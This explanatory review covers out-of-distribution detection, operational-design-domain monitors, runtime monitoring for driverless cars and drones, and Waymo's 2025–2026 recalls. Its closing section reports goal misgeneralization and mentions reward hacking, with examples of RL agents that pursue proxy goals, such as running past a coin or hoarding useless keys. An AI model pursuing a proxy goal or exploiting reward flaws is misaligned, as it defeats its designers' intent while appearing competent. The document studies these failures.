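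A harder version of the test counts blurred, stylised or otherwise altered pictures of known classes as in-distribution. On ImageNet, the near-OOD AUROC of most methods fell by more than 10% in this version, so many of the detectors were reacting to changes of style as well as to new content.

Newer classifiers do much better on the easy tests. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) ran 21 detectors on EVA02-L, a strong classifier, and reported the best result for each dataset. The best detector for each dataset wrongly accepted 1.2% of images in a set of plants, 16.9% in NINCO (one of OpenOOD's near sets) and 65.0% in the researchers' own new dataset. These figures are somewhat optimistic, because a developer would have to choose a detector before knowing which dataset it would face.

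The new dataset contains 655 images from ImageNet's validation set that were mislabeled and belong to none of ImageNet's thousand classes. One shows a Denison barb, a small freshwater fish, labeled as an electric ray. The test is unusually hard because people had already mistaken all of these objects for familiar ones, but it is a fair sample of the confusions that a detector would ideally catch. The results also show that similar AUROCs can accompany very different false positive rates. The best AUROC was 84.2% on this dataset and 83.3% on an older one, IN1k-OOD, but the best FPR@95 was almost 17 points lower on the older dataset, at 48.2%.

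Detectors built on CLIP, a model trained on images paired with text, also do worse on near out-of-distribution inputs than on far ones. With CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution data, *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) reports an FPR@95 of 37% on CIFAR-100 and 0.00% on handwritten digits.

Some published gains disappear when the OOD data come from a new source. Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty*, studied detectors fitted using sample OOD images. The usual test uses other images from the same OOD dataset, but Lee and Kang withheld the whole dataset from fitting. Across 11 ImageNet classifiers, a score with no fitting had an average AUROC of 89.1%. A linear rule fitted to the features averaged 98.9% under the usual test but only 91.7% on withheld datasets. On CIFAR-100, the fitted rule scored 94.5% under the usual test and 74.7% on withheld datasets, below the 80.8%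 achieved without fitting. The fitted rule had mostly learned to recognise particular datasets. Tuning a single constant on OpenOOD's validation set did not inflate scores in this way.

### One unfamiliar input in a thousand

Benchmarks often contain thousands of OOD images, but such inputs may be rare in deployment. Suppose 1 input in 1,000 is OOD, and a detector catches 95% of those while flagging 5% of ordinary inputs. Its FPR@95 is 5% under either convention, far better than the near-OOD results above.

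A million inputs then include 1,000 OOD ones, of which the detector flags 950. It also flags 49,950 of the 999,000 ordinary inputs. The share of alarms that are real is

$$\frac{0.001 \times 0.95}{0.001 \times 0.95 + 0.999 \times 0.05} = \frac{950}{50{,}900} \approx 1.9\%.$$

More than 98% of the alarms are false. For half of them to be real, with the detector still catching 95% of OOD inputs, the developer would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 5% to about 0.095%. If 10% of inputs were OOD instead, 68% of alarms would be real with no change to the detector. AUROC would be the same in both cases, because it measures how often the detector scores a random OOD input as more unusual than a random ordinary one, regardless of how common each is.

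The detector can still be useful when most of its alarms are false. Only 50 of the 949,100 inputs it accepts are OOD, or about 1 in 19,000, compared with 1 in 1,000 among all inputs. Whether this reduction justifies 50,000 false alarms depends on how disruptive each alarm is. Checking the input again with a slower model may cause little disruption, but an emergency stop causes much more. If the detector missed 65% of OOD inputs, as the best one did on the mislabelled ImageNet images, the share among accepted inputs would only fall to about 1 in 1,460.

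*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* therefore advises developers to write their requirements as a pair of error rates instead of asking for "a robust OOD detector". A useful requirement would also state how often the developer expects OOD inputs, although this may be the hardest of the three numbers to estimate.

### When detection cannot be learned

The results so far could reflect the weaknesses of particular methods. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) asked what any method could achieve if it learned only from in-distribution examples. They considered sets of pairs, each made up of an in-distribution source and an OOD source. Detection is learnable for a set if some algorithm's error approaches the best achievable error on every pair as the number of examples grows. They proved that no algorithm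 can do this if the set includes all possible pairs.

When ordinary and OOD inputs overlap, the best rule for flagging them depends on how common OOD inputs are. Suppose that foggy images make up 10% of ordinary inputs and 30% of OOD ones, and let $\alpha$ be the share of all inputs that are OOD. Accepting foggy images causes fewer mistakes than flagging them if $(1-\alpha)\times 0.1 > \alpha \times 0.3$, which means $\alpha < 25\%$. If $\alpha$ is higher, flagging them is better. The training examples are the same in both cases, so an algorithm trained only on those examples cannot learn the right rule for both.

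Detection can remain unlearnable even if no input comes from both sources. A finite training set leaves gaps, and the same gap may contain ordinary inputs in one possible case and OOD inputs in another. For this situation, Fang and colleagues proved a second impossibility theorem, which covers detectors of limited complexity. A journal version, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), extends both theorems to AUROC, so not knowing $\alpha$ is not the only source of the difficulty.

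Fang and colleagues also identify conditions under which detection can be learned. One such case is when images differ clearly from the training data in both content and style, which is roughly what the benchmarks call "far". They conclude that different situations need different algorithms and that we should not expect a universal one.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, reply that this standard is stricter than necessary because it requires a single limit on the number of training examples that works for every world in the set. When they let the number depend on the world, several of the negative results become positive. For example, detection becomes learnable if every OOD input lies more than some fixed distance $\tau$ from every possible ordinary input.

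Their algorithm accepts an input only if the training data rule out that it is OOD. If the two sources are separated by a gap of $\tau$, it accepts every input within $\tau$ of a training example, which is nearest-neighbour detection with $k = 1$. The theory gives some support to a method that people already use. Garov and Chaudhuri also strengthened one of the negative results by showing that detection can be unlearnable, even under the weaker standard, when the two sources do not overlap but have no minimum gap between them.

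The dispute is therefore about whether there is a gap between ordinary and OOD inputs, which a developer can't establish from the training data. The barb and the electric ray suggest that some OOD inputs will be very close to ordinary ones. Distance also depends on how the network represents its inputs, so two images that look different to a person may have nearly identical features.

### Whether the scores measure novelty

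Li and colleagues argue that the common out-of-distribution scores measure the wrong things. Distance-based scores measure whether an input has unusual features, and logit-based scores measure whether the classifier is unsure which label to choose. Neither is the same as whether the input came from a different distribution.

To demonstrate the problem with features, researchers trained a network to distinguish aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The network had never needed to tell cats from dogs, and its features for the two overlapped almost completely. Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 53.7%, barely better than guessing. The researchers also estimated the best result that such features allow by training a linear classifier on both in-distribution and OOD features, which no real detector could do. On a difficult ImageNet test, this classifier still had an error of more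 than 5%, even with features from a very large model pretrained on internet-scale data.

A classifier's uncertainty is an unreliable sign that an input is OOD. A photograph that contains several ImageNet objects is ambiguous but still in-distribution, and scores based on logits separated such photographs from OOD images with an AUROC of only about 60%. Classifiers can also be wrongly confident about OOD images, which led these scores to accept more than 60% of them on average across 14 ImageNet classifiers.

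An alternative is to model the probability $p(x)$ of ordinary inputs directly and flag the improbable ones. Li and colleagues show with a one-dimensional example that a better model of the ordinary data can be a worse detector. Ordinary inputs follow a bell curve centred on 0, and OOD inputs follow one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The correct model of the ordinary data flags values far from 0 on either side, including ordinary values on the left, and its AUROC is 85.5%. A badly wrong model, centred far to the left, ranks larger values as more suspicious and has an AUROC of 92.1%. The best score depends on where the OOD inputs are, and $p(x)$ contains no information about that.

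Adding an extra class for "anything else", which Li and colleagues consider the most natural remedy, also requires knowing what to expect. They trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, using cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. It recognised bottles and cans as "anything else" but had trouble with hamsters and mice, which look more like porcupines.

There are two partial replies. The first comes from Rozumnyi and colleagues, whose experiments suggest that broadly trained models often do have the features they need. They tested eight vision-language models, which learn from images with captions and can compare an image with any piece of text. Their detector compares each image with the names of the thousand ImageNet classes and with a list of other names, and flags the image if the other names match too well. Without the second list, the models wrongly accepted 77.8%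 of the mislabelled ImageNet images on average. This fell to 58.6% when a language model supplied names of close relatives for each class, and to 13.8% when the researchers supplied the correct names. Once the models had the correct names, they could usually distinguish the objects, which answers the objection about overlapping features. But the results support Li and colleagues' other point, that a detector works much better if its designer knows what it will face.

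The other reply is that novelty is the wrong target. In *Towards Rigorous Design of OoD Detectors*, Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2023) consider the phrase "differ significantly from the training data" too ambiguous to support a safety claim. They propose showing that the network's error rate stays below a set limit on the inputs the detector accepts. By that standard, it is reasonable to flag an ordinary but ambiguous photograph, and harmless to accept a blurry photograph of a dog if the classifier still labels it correctly. This answers part of the objection, since some of the failures that Li and colleagues count would no longer matter. But if the network confidently labels a dog as a cat and the detector accepts the image, that is an error under either standard.

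### Language models trained on the web

"Unlike the training data" is easier to define for a system with a single task. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a sentence unrelated to films would be OOD for a system that rates how positive a film review is. A general-purpose language model has no single task, and its training data include much of the public web, which covers film reviews and nearly everything else.

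Almost any long prompt is a new sequence of words on a familiar topic, so a useful definition of novelty has to fall somewhere between exact wording and topic. Somebody has to choose which kind of similarity matters. For example, a contract in Portuguese might be familiar in its language, format and subject but contain a combination of clauses that no lawyer has written before. Outsiders usually can't check what a model was trained on, because developers seldom publish the full training data.

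The probability a language model assigns to a text is an unreliable out-of-distribution score because it depends heavily on how predictable the words are. A page of telephone numbers is improbable even though the web is full of them, and a sentence repeated fifty times becomes highly predictable even though people rarely write that way. Li and colleagues' argument about $p(x)$ applies here too.

Researchers therefore tend to use a smaller reference set instead of the full training data. Li and colleagues used a version of BART, a 2019 language model, that was trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They treated that task's dataset, Multi-NLI, as in-distribution, and the model was 96.3% accurate on it. The uncertainty-based scores wrongly classified as in-distribution more than 95% of examples from a second dataset, SNLI, and more than 92%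 from a third, QNLI.

Accepting QNLI examples is a more worrying failure than accepting SNLI examples. SNLI has the same task and the same three possible answers as Multi-NLI, so BART may well get many of the accepted examples right. QNLI has a different task, which is to decide whether a sentence contains the answer to a question. BART is much smaller than current models, so the figures are better evidence of how such tests define "OOD" than of how well a detector would work on a modern chatbot.

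Tests of vision-language models make the same substitution with a list of labels. CLIP learned from images across the web and has probably seen many of the objects that ImageNet leaves out, but those objects still count as OOD in a benchmark because their names are not on the list. These tests measure whether an input belongs to a chosen task. If an airline used a sample of real customer questions as the reference set for its assistant, a detector would ideally flag a request for a sonnet, even though the underlying model could easily write one.

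## Recognising in operation that conditions have changed

An ODD monitor and an OOD detector both run while a system is working and raise an alarm when conditions look wrong. The ODD monitor compares current conditions with those the designer specified, while the OOD detector compares an input with the training data. The two are easy to conflate. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, for example, treats OOD detection as a way to recognise when a system has left its ODD.

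### Outside the domain or outside the data

The invented taxi from earlier may use residential and arterial roads with limits up to 40 mph, in daylight and in no more than light or moderate rain. It could meet any of these four situations:

| | Resembles the training data | Does not resemble the training data |
|---|---|---|
| **Inside the ODD** | A dry 30 mph street at midday | A grand piano lying on that street |
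| **Outside the ODD** | A 45 mph road that looks just like a 40 mph one | A motorway at night in a snowstorm |

Only the snowstorm should trigger both the ODD monitor and the OOD detector. The piano doesn't trigger the ODD monitor, because the taxi's ODD contains no condition about pianos. The 45 mph road looks normal on camera, so the OOD detector doesn't flag it, but the ODD monitor can detect it immediately using a map of speed limits.

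Conditions that are outside the ODD but familiar from training are common when the training data cover more than the ODD. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, checked a public set of runway images against an ODD for landing aircraft. Of the 12,212 training images, 7,868 (64%) lay inside it. The other 36% were outside the ODD but would still be in-distribution for a network trained on the whole set.

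*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* uses traffic signs to show what can go wrong inside the ODD. A car built for the European market may meet a rare sign that appeared in only a few training images, or a sign that the network failed to learn because of how the developers trained it. The review counts both as OOD but inside the ODD, whereas a Chinese sign would be outside the ODD. The OOD label fits the unlearned sign poorly, since the training data may have contained plenty of examples. That sign matters because the model gets it wrong, which is a different property from being OOD or outside the ODD.

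### Whether the model is wrong

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue that a monitor's real job is to catch the model's errors. They define a model's scope as the set of inputs on which its answer is correct:

$$\mathcal{D}_f = \{x : f(x) = \Omega(x)\},$$

where $\Omega(x)$ is the true answer. An ideal monitor would reject every input outside $\mathcal{D}_f$ and accept the rest. Unlike the training distribution, this set depends on the particular model, so a better network has a larger scope even if its training data are the same.

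A network can still classify many images correctly after conditions have changed. One network recognised 93.7% of ordinary test images, 80.4% of the same images brightened by a factor of two, and 37.9% at a factor of four. There is no obvious brightness at which the images become OOD. A detector that rejected all the images at a factor of two would discard about four correct answers for every wrong one.

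Guérin and colleagues then asked how safe a system would be with a perfect OOD detector. They took three image datasets as in-distribution and paired each with nine OOD sets, of which three contained unfamiliar classes, three contained altered images (brightened, blurred or pixelated) and three contained adversarial images, which have small changes designed to fool a network. They used two network designs, which made 54 scenarios. Because they knew which images were OOD, they could simulate a detector that made no mistakes.

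Even on unfamiliar classes, where it should do best, a perfect out-of-distribution detector caught less than 93% of the network's errors in the median scenario. It caught a smaller share on altered and adversarial images, where it also rejected many correct answers. The errors it missed were on ordinary images.

These percentages depend heavily on how many OOD images the test contains. Suppose a network with 93.7% accuracy on ordinary images sees 10,000 of them and makes 630 errors. It also sees 10,000 images of unfamiliar classes, all of which it must get wrong. A perfect OOD detector catches 10,000 of the 10,630 errors, or 94%. If there are only 100 unfamiliar images, it catches 100 of 730 errors, or 14%. A benchmark with equal numbers of ordinary and unfamiliar images therefore makes OOD detection look much more useful than it would be where unfamiliar inputs are rare.

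The researchers also compared six monitors across all 54 scenarios, and the rankings depended on whether the target was OOD inputs or errors. One monitor, Outside-the-Box, draws boxes around the features of the training images and rejects anything outside them. It caught the largest share of errors but not of OOD inputs. When the researchers left out training images that the network had misclassified, a simpler version of this monitor caught 77% of errors instead of 75%, and the share of its alarms that were correct stayed at 68%.

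This is a good reason to test monitors on errors, but it does not make OOD detection redundant. To count errors, a developer needs labelled examples of the relevant conditions. A developer who has never thought of flooded roads has no test images of them, so an alarm based on unfamiliarity may be the only one available. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's guidance, as quoted in *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components* (Torens, Jünger and colleagues, 2025), requires an applicant to specify all three kinds of check: ODD monitoring, performance monitoring and the detection of OOD inputs.

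### What engineers ask of a detector

Cheng and colleagues, who proposed judging a detector by the network's error rate on the inputs it accepts, turn this idea into two requirements. Let $A$ be the set of inputs that the detector accepts, $D$ the set that can occur inside the ODD, and $C$ the set on which the network is certain of its answer. They require

$$A \subseteq D \quad\text{and}\quad A \subseteq C.$$

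The detector must reject every input from outside the ODD and every input the network is uncertain about. The developer can check these two requirements separately.

To test $A \subseteq D$, a developer needs data from outside the ODD, but a car that never leaves its ODD collects none. Cheng and colleagues suggest first releasing the sensors in a driver assistance feature, which owners will use in all kinds of conditions, and later adding automated driving with a narrower ODD. For $A \subseteq C$, they propose making many tiny random changes to an input and checking whether the network keeps giving the same answer, rather than relying on the network's own confidence.

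They also point out that if the ODD is the city of Munich, an ordinary OOD detector is unlikely to distinguish Munich from other German cities, so $A \subseteq D$ fails. They advise describing the ODD through features that a detector can analyse, such as weather or the appearance of pedestrians. But a satellite positioning receiver can check a city boundary very reliably. If the system accepts an input only when both the ODD monitor and the OOD detector accept it, the two together can satisfy the requirement even though the detector alone cannot.

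*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* also calls for developers to have an update strategy that defines the immediate response to an alarm, how to assess its impact and how to correct its cause. The system should log any evidence at run time that would invalidate its safety case. Even a detector with very low error rates does little for safety if nobody has decided what the vehicle should do when it raises an alarm.

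### Three monitors and their results

Sämann and Gross (2023), in *Online Out-of-Domain Detection for Automated Driving*, built a detector for a change of surroundings. They started with a network that labels each part of a road scene, froze it, and added a second output that learned to reconstruct the camera image. Reconstruction should work well on images like those in training and badly on others. They measured its quality in decibels:

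$$\text{PSNR} = 10\log_{10}\frac{1}{\text{MSE}},$$

where MSE is the mean squared difference between the image and its reconstruction. An error of 0.01 gives 20 dB and an error of 0.05 gives 13 dB.

The training data were 2,392 computer-generated images of roads at dawn. The test used 1,775 dawn images from other sequences and 13,921 images from ten other conditions, including night, fog, rain and summer. Most dawn images scored between 18 and 22 dB and most of the others between 13 and 20 dB, so a single image's score was often not enough to tell which group it belonged to. When Sämann and Gross averaged the scores over 50 consecutive images, the two groups no longer overlapped.

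At the dataset's rate of five images per second, fifty images took ten seconds, which is a long wait in a moving car. The researchers expect a higher frame rate to shorten the wait. Averaging suits lasting changes, such as nightfall, but it would hide a piano in view for only two seconds. The result also shows that a separating threshold exists for these sequences, but choosing one in advance for new roads is harder.

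The detector also accepts a much narrower range of conditions than an ODD would. Few developers would exclude summer from a car's ODD, but this detector treats summer images as unfamiliar because all its training images showed dawn. For single images, the network did not reliably label the scene more accurately when the reconstruction was better. Among the unfamiliar images, accuracy fell slightly as reconstruction improved.

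Torens and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center tested an ODD monitor in flight. They used a small six-rotor drone to represent an air taxi, which must not land while people are on the landing pad. A neural network searched the drone's camera images for people, represented by mannequins. The ODD allowed heights of 20 to 50 metres, speeds up to 10 metres a second and camera angles within 10 degrees of vertical, all inside a fixed area. The monitor checked these limits using positioning data, motion sensors and a terrain map, so it did not have to interpret the camera images.

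The drone made twelve flights in October 2022 and recorded 6,993 images. On some flights the team deliberately went outside the ODD's limits, for example by flying at 80 metres or tilting the camera by 45 degrees. The team labelled 587 randomly chosen images by hand. On these images, 74% of the network's detections were correct and it found 51% of the mannequins. On the labelled images inside the ODD, the figures were 96% and 87%.

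An OOD monitor measured the brightness, saturation, edges and entropy (how varied the pixels are) of the camera images. To imitate a faulty camera, the team stuck three layers of clear tape over the lens. The tape broke none of the ODD monitor's limits and hardly changed brightness, saturation or entropy. But the edge score was at most 0.01 on the blurred images and at least 0.1 on the flights inside the ODD, so a simple threshold could separate them.

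The results are encouraging, but the network still missed 13% of the mannequins inside its ODD, and missing a person on a landing pad is the most dangerous error it can make. The monitor was also not connected to the autopilot. In the team's design, a warning light comes on when the monitor is filtering out images, and a pilot then looks at the picture and decides what to do.

Dario and colleagues compared all three kinds of monitor on the same task, which was to find the runway in an image taken during a landing. Their ODD monitor checked the aircraft's position and angle, and their OOD monitor used the same four image properties as the German team. A third monitor looked at the network's internal features for signs of an error. The network was wrong on 20.2% of 2,212 test images, by a strict standard that required it to locate the runway precisely. Their published rates give the following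 results:

| Monitor | Share of errors caught | Share of all images rejected | Error rate on accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 20.2% |
| ODD | 23% | 21% | 19.6% |
| OOD | 20% | 19% | 19.9% |
| Model error | 20% | 11% | 18.1% |
| All three | 48% | 41% | 17.7% |

The researchers conclude that the monitors complement one another, because together the three catch nearly as many errors as their separate totals would suggest. They also consider the number of false alarms too high for a safety-critical system. But the table suggests that the ODD and OOD monitors barely beat chance here, since a monitor that rejected 21% of images at random would catch about 21% of the errors. The model-error monitor caught almost twice as many errors as chance would.

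The OOD monitor was more useful when the researchers corrupted the images. It rejected every image with the heaviest noise, on which the network was wrong 82% of the time. However, it also rejected nearly every image with the mildest noise, on which the network was right 68% of the time. The ODD monitor could not detect the noise at all, because noise in an image does not change the aircraft's position.

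Even an ODD monitor that reliably checks a boundary does little to reduce errors unless the system performs worse outside that boundary. The German flights exceeded their limits by wide margins, and the network performed much worse there. In the runway test, the error rate was almost the same inside and outside the ODD. A developer can check for such a difference before deployment by measuring performance on both sides of each limit.

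### A separate guard for each situation

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, put less trust in learned components and more in simple devices that can overrule them, which they call guards. A radar that triggers emergency braking is one example. Engineers can analyse a conventional guard thoroughly enough to justify a claim such as "no more than one failure in a million demands", something Bloomfield and Rushby consider infeasible for a neural network.

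A guard that relies on the same picture of the surroundings as the main system can stop a bad decision, but it will share any mistake in perception. For example, a rule against driving into a closed lane has no effect if the shared perception system has not detected the cones. A backup guard with its own conventional sensors avoids this problem, but its picture of the road is cruder, and it may brake too often or too hard.

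To reduce these false alarms, Bloomfield and Rushby propose dividing the ODD into micro-ODDs, each with its own guard. In dense traffic, the guard might combine forward radar with emergency braking. On a fast road, it might look further ahead using cameras and conventional (non-AI) image processing, and respond by controlling the car's speed. A detector identifies the current micro-ODD and selects the matching guard. Each guard can be simple because it handles only one kind of situation.

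The proposal depends on this detector, because an error can select the wrong guard. Bloomfield and Rushby think its task is simple enough that it may not need AI. That is plausible for telling a fast road from a traffic jam, where a map and a speedometer provide most of the information needed, but much less plausible for detecting temporary conditions such as roadworks, when people may be working on foot in a lane that is usually fast and empty.

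### Waymo's recalls in 2025 and 2026

Waymo's recall filings describe how recognition and response fail in a working fleet. The company owns its driverless cars, so it usually carries out a recall by changing their software or restricting where they drive. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) covers cars that stopped, or began to stop, for a school bus with flashing red lights. In some circumstances they then drove on while the lights were still flashing or the stop arm was still extended.

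On April 20, 2026, a car detected water on a flooded road but drove on, which is a clearer case of detection without the right response. The car lacked a rule to stop or turn back when it detected flooding, so a better flood detector would not have helped.

Waymo's same-day remedy kept cars off faster roads when flooding was likely, and did not depend on the car's own assessment of conditions. The filing with NHTSA describes it as a change to the "approved scope of operation". Waymo's Safety Board decided on a recall four days later. NHTSA's letter acknowledging the recall still listed the final remedy as under development.

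Missed detection also occurred at the closed freeway lanes. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists one event on April 11 and five on April 19 in Phoenix, in which cars failed to recognise signs for closed ramps and drove past them into construction zones. Contractors had planned these closures, so Waymo could in principle have learned about them without a camera. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved the cars' awareness of and response to closures.

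On May 18, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between traffic cones into freeway lanes with active construction. Waymo said the system had wrongly prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. A car that detects the cones but prioritises another hazard needs different priorities, and a guard using the same perception system might be enough to stop it. A car that doesn't recognise the zone needs better perception or outside information.

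Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day. In its first recall report to NHTSA, on June 17, it promised software to help cars avoid construction zones and detect when they were inside one. According to the amended filing of July 2, the finished software recognises construction zones better, gives them a higher priority and slows the car when it may be in one. Waymo also improved its handling of closures planned in advance and gave its remote staff more ways to help a car that had entered one. It began updating the cars on June 16, resumed freeway driving on June 25 and finished the updates by June 29.

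Waymo cars entered closed lanes again on November 5, when three drove into an active construction closure on US Route 101, according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, also describes a car that tried to pass highway patrol officers while they were slowing traffic on another freeway. Starting November 11, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, citing "recurring incursions" into construction zones. *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) reports that the restriction applies to Waymo's permits for both passenger service and driverless testing. It will stay in place until Waymo corrects the problems, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*.

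Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that Waymo stopped freeway rides in every market, although the order covers only California. Waymo issued two more recalls later in November. Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that they cover all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles. One concerns closed freeway lanes and the other cars that did not stay stopped for police hand signals, which resembles the school bus problem. Hale (2026), in *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet*, counts 11 entries into closed lanes and notes that the cars were staying off freeways because there was no final remedy.

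Narrowing the permitted scope was the quickest remedy each time. Waymo could keep its cars away from flood-prone roads within hours and off freeways within a day, while the June software took about a month. A restriction also works before anyone knows why the cars are failing, because cars kept off freeways cannot enter closed freeway lanes. But it reduces service, and someone still has to decide when to lift it. Cars drove into more closures after both the April measures and the June update, so Waymo's evidence that the problem was under control was too weak both times.

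A more precise restriction would permit freeways but exclude construction zones. ISO's vocabulary for ODDs includes temporary structures, so a developer could easily write such a condition. Enforcing it is harder, because the monitor has to recognise the zone in time. The monitor could identify some zones from records of planned closures before the car arrived, but when a crew closes a lane after an accident, the closure may not appear in any record for several minutes.

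The incidents also came in groups, with five on one day in April, seven on one day in May and three on one day in November. Cars with the same software tend to make the same mistake at the same place, whereas when a human driver misreads a row of cones, most other drivers usually read it correctly. The first incursion is therefore a strong warning that the next car may make the same mistake, and the operator can act on it if reports reach the control centre quickly enough to close that stretch of road to the rest of the fleet.

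### What a crash rate leaves out

Supporters of driverless cars can reply that people also drive into floods and closed lanes, and that the total number of crashes matters more than a list of unusual incidents. The right way to test this claim about average risk is to compare the cars with human drivers in the same service areas. If a fleet has far fewer serious crashes per mile than those drivers, it may well be safer overall, even with the faults described above.

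But such a comparison gives little information about the faults themselves. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* reports Waymo's statement that the closed-lane problem had led to no known collisions or injuries, so these incidents would add nothing to a crash count. Suppose that one entry into a closed lane in 100 causes a crash. Eleven entries would then have about a 90% chance of causing no crashes, in which case the crash rate would be the same whether or not the cars had the fault.

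Changes of scope also complicate the comparison. When Waymo takes its cars off freeways and away from flood-prone roads, the mix of roads and weather in its mileage changes, and its crash rate may change even if the software does not. A fair human benchmark has to reflect the same mix. An operator could measure the fault directly by recording how often its cars enter the construction closures they approach, and comparing that rate with the rate for human drivers at the same closures.

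## How a system can keep its abilities and pursue the wrong goal

In most of the failures described so far, a system did not recognise something or had no suitable response to it. A learned system can also recognise everything it needs to, act skilfully and still do the wrong thing, because its training left open what it was supposed to achieve.

### Two goals that fit the same record

*Goal Misgeneralization*, by Shah and colleagues, includes a flight-booking example simple enough to check by hand. An assistant learns a user's taste from past bookings. It gives each flight the score

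$$\theta_{\text{cost}}\cdot\text{cost} + \theta_{\text{stops}}\cdot\text{stops} + \theta_{\text{night}}\cdot\text{night},$$

and looks for weights that would have led to the user's actual choices. The user, Alice, strongly dislikes stops and also dislikes night flights and high prices, so her true weights are (−1, −5, −3). On both recorded occasions she took a non-stop night flight over flights with one stop. The weights (1, −5, 2) explain both choices equally well, because they also favour non-stop flights, but they treat high prices and night travel as attractions.

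Suppose Alice's next options are both non-stop, a day flight at a price of 4 and a night flight at a price of 9. Her true weights score them −4 and −12. The other weights score them 4 and 11, so an assistant that had learned those would book the night flight, which she likes less. It would make this mistake even though its examples were correct and it reads prices and departure times accurately, because both sets of weights rank the same option first in every choice on record.

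Two neural network policies (rules for choosing actions) can do equally well in training and behave differently elsewhere. Which one training produces depends partly on chance and partly on the learning process's inductive bias, its tendency to find some solutions before others. Langosco and colleagues expect a policy to learn a proxy goal instead of the intended one when the proxy is simpler or gives more frequent feedback. They compare this with evolution, which selected humans for leaving descendants but produced people who mostly care about things like food and love.

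More training of the same kind doesn't help. The agent that ran past the coin had trained on 100,000 levels, and from this variety it learned to handle obstacles in levels it had never seen. But in all of the training levels, getting to the end also meant getting the coin.

### Broken skills, wrong goals and wrong rewards

One of Shah and colleagues' examples shows a capability failure and goal misgeneralization in the same agent. The agent received rewards for visiting coloured spheres in the right order and penalties for visiting them in the wrong one. During training, an expert bot that knew the order was often present, and the agent learned to follow it. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. When they replaced the expert with a bot that used a wrong order, the agent skilfully followed that bot around the obstacles and kept collecting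 penalties.

The second failure was worse. An agent that stands still earns about zero reward, but this one earned far less than an agent moving at random. It could also see its past rewards, so it had the information it needed to notice the problem.

Goal misgeneralization differs from a badly specified reward, where the designer's scoring rule favours the wrong behaviour. To tell the two apart, Langosco and colleagues look at how the bad behaviour scores under the training reward. If it scores well, the reward was wrong; if it scores badly, as when an agent rewarded for coins runs past one, the system has learned to pursue something else. The two faults also need different remedies, because rewriting a correct reward will not help an agent that never met a situation where the proxy goal failed.

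*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that the two faults can occur together. Some writers also use the terms loosely. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) lists goal misgeneralization among the "synonymous or closely related" names for reward hacking, in which a model scores well by exploiting flaws in the reward.

### Coins, mazes and keys

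Langosco and colleagues adapted their main experiments from Procgen, a set of video games that generates new levels automatically. The agents saw only the screen. In each experiment the researchers kept the task the same and changed the layout or objects at test time:

| Game | In training | At test | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | Coin at the right-hand end | Coin in a random place | Ran to the right-hand end |
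| Maze, first version | Cheese in the upper right corner | Cheese in a random place | Went to the upper right corner |
| Maze, second version | A yellow diagonal line | A yellow gem and a red diagonal line | Usually went to the gem |
| Keys and chests | Twice as many chests as keys | Twice as many keys as chests | Collected all the keys before opening the last chests |

In CoinRun, an agent that ignores the coin will still sometimes hit it by accident. Langosco and colleagues therefore estimated how often an agent would touch an invisible coin. Their agent missed the visible coin less often than the estimated rate for an invisible one, so the coin may have had some influence on its behavior. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different training algorithm, and their agent earned almost the same reward whether or not it could see the coin.

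When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of training levels, the agent went for it far more reliably, and raising that percentage helped further. In the replication, varying the coin's position within the last fifth of the level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere.

But 2% isn't a general safety threshold. In the first maze, the researchers let the cheese appear anywhere in a region around the corner and gradually enlarged that region. Performance improved, but the agent kept relying on location until the region was quite large, long after the corner had stopped being a reliable clue.

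In the second maze, the agent chose the yellow gem over the red line 89% of the time in 102 trials, leaving out cases where it had to cross the line to reach the gem. This choice is an error only if the designer wanted the agent to seek lines, since nothing in the training showed whether colour or shape mattered. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) found the same preference in simplified mazes. It also notes that even an agent moving at random usually reaches one of the objects before time runs out, so researchers learn little from counting which object an agent reaches unless they also measure its skill.

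The keys and chests game shows that the proxy does not have to match the reward perfectly. The agent earned rewards only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. When keys were scarce, collecting every key was a good strategy. When they were plentiful, half of them were useless, but the agent still went out of its way to collect them. Occasionally it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of keys in its inventory, displayed in a corner of the screen.

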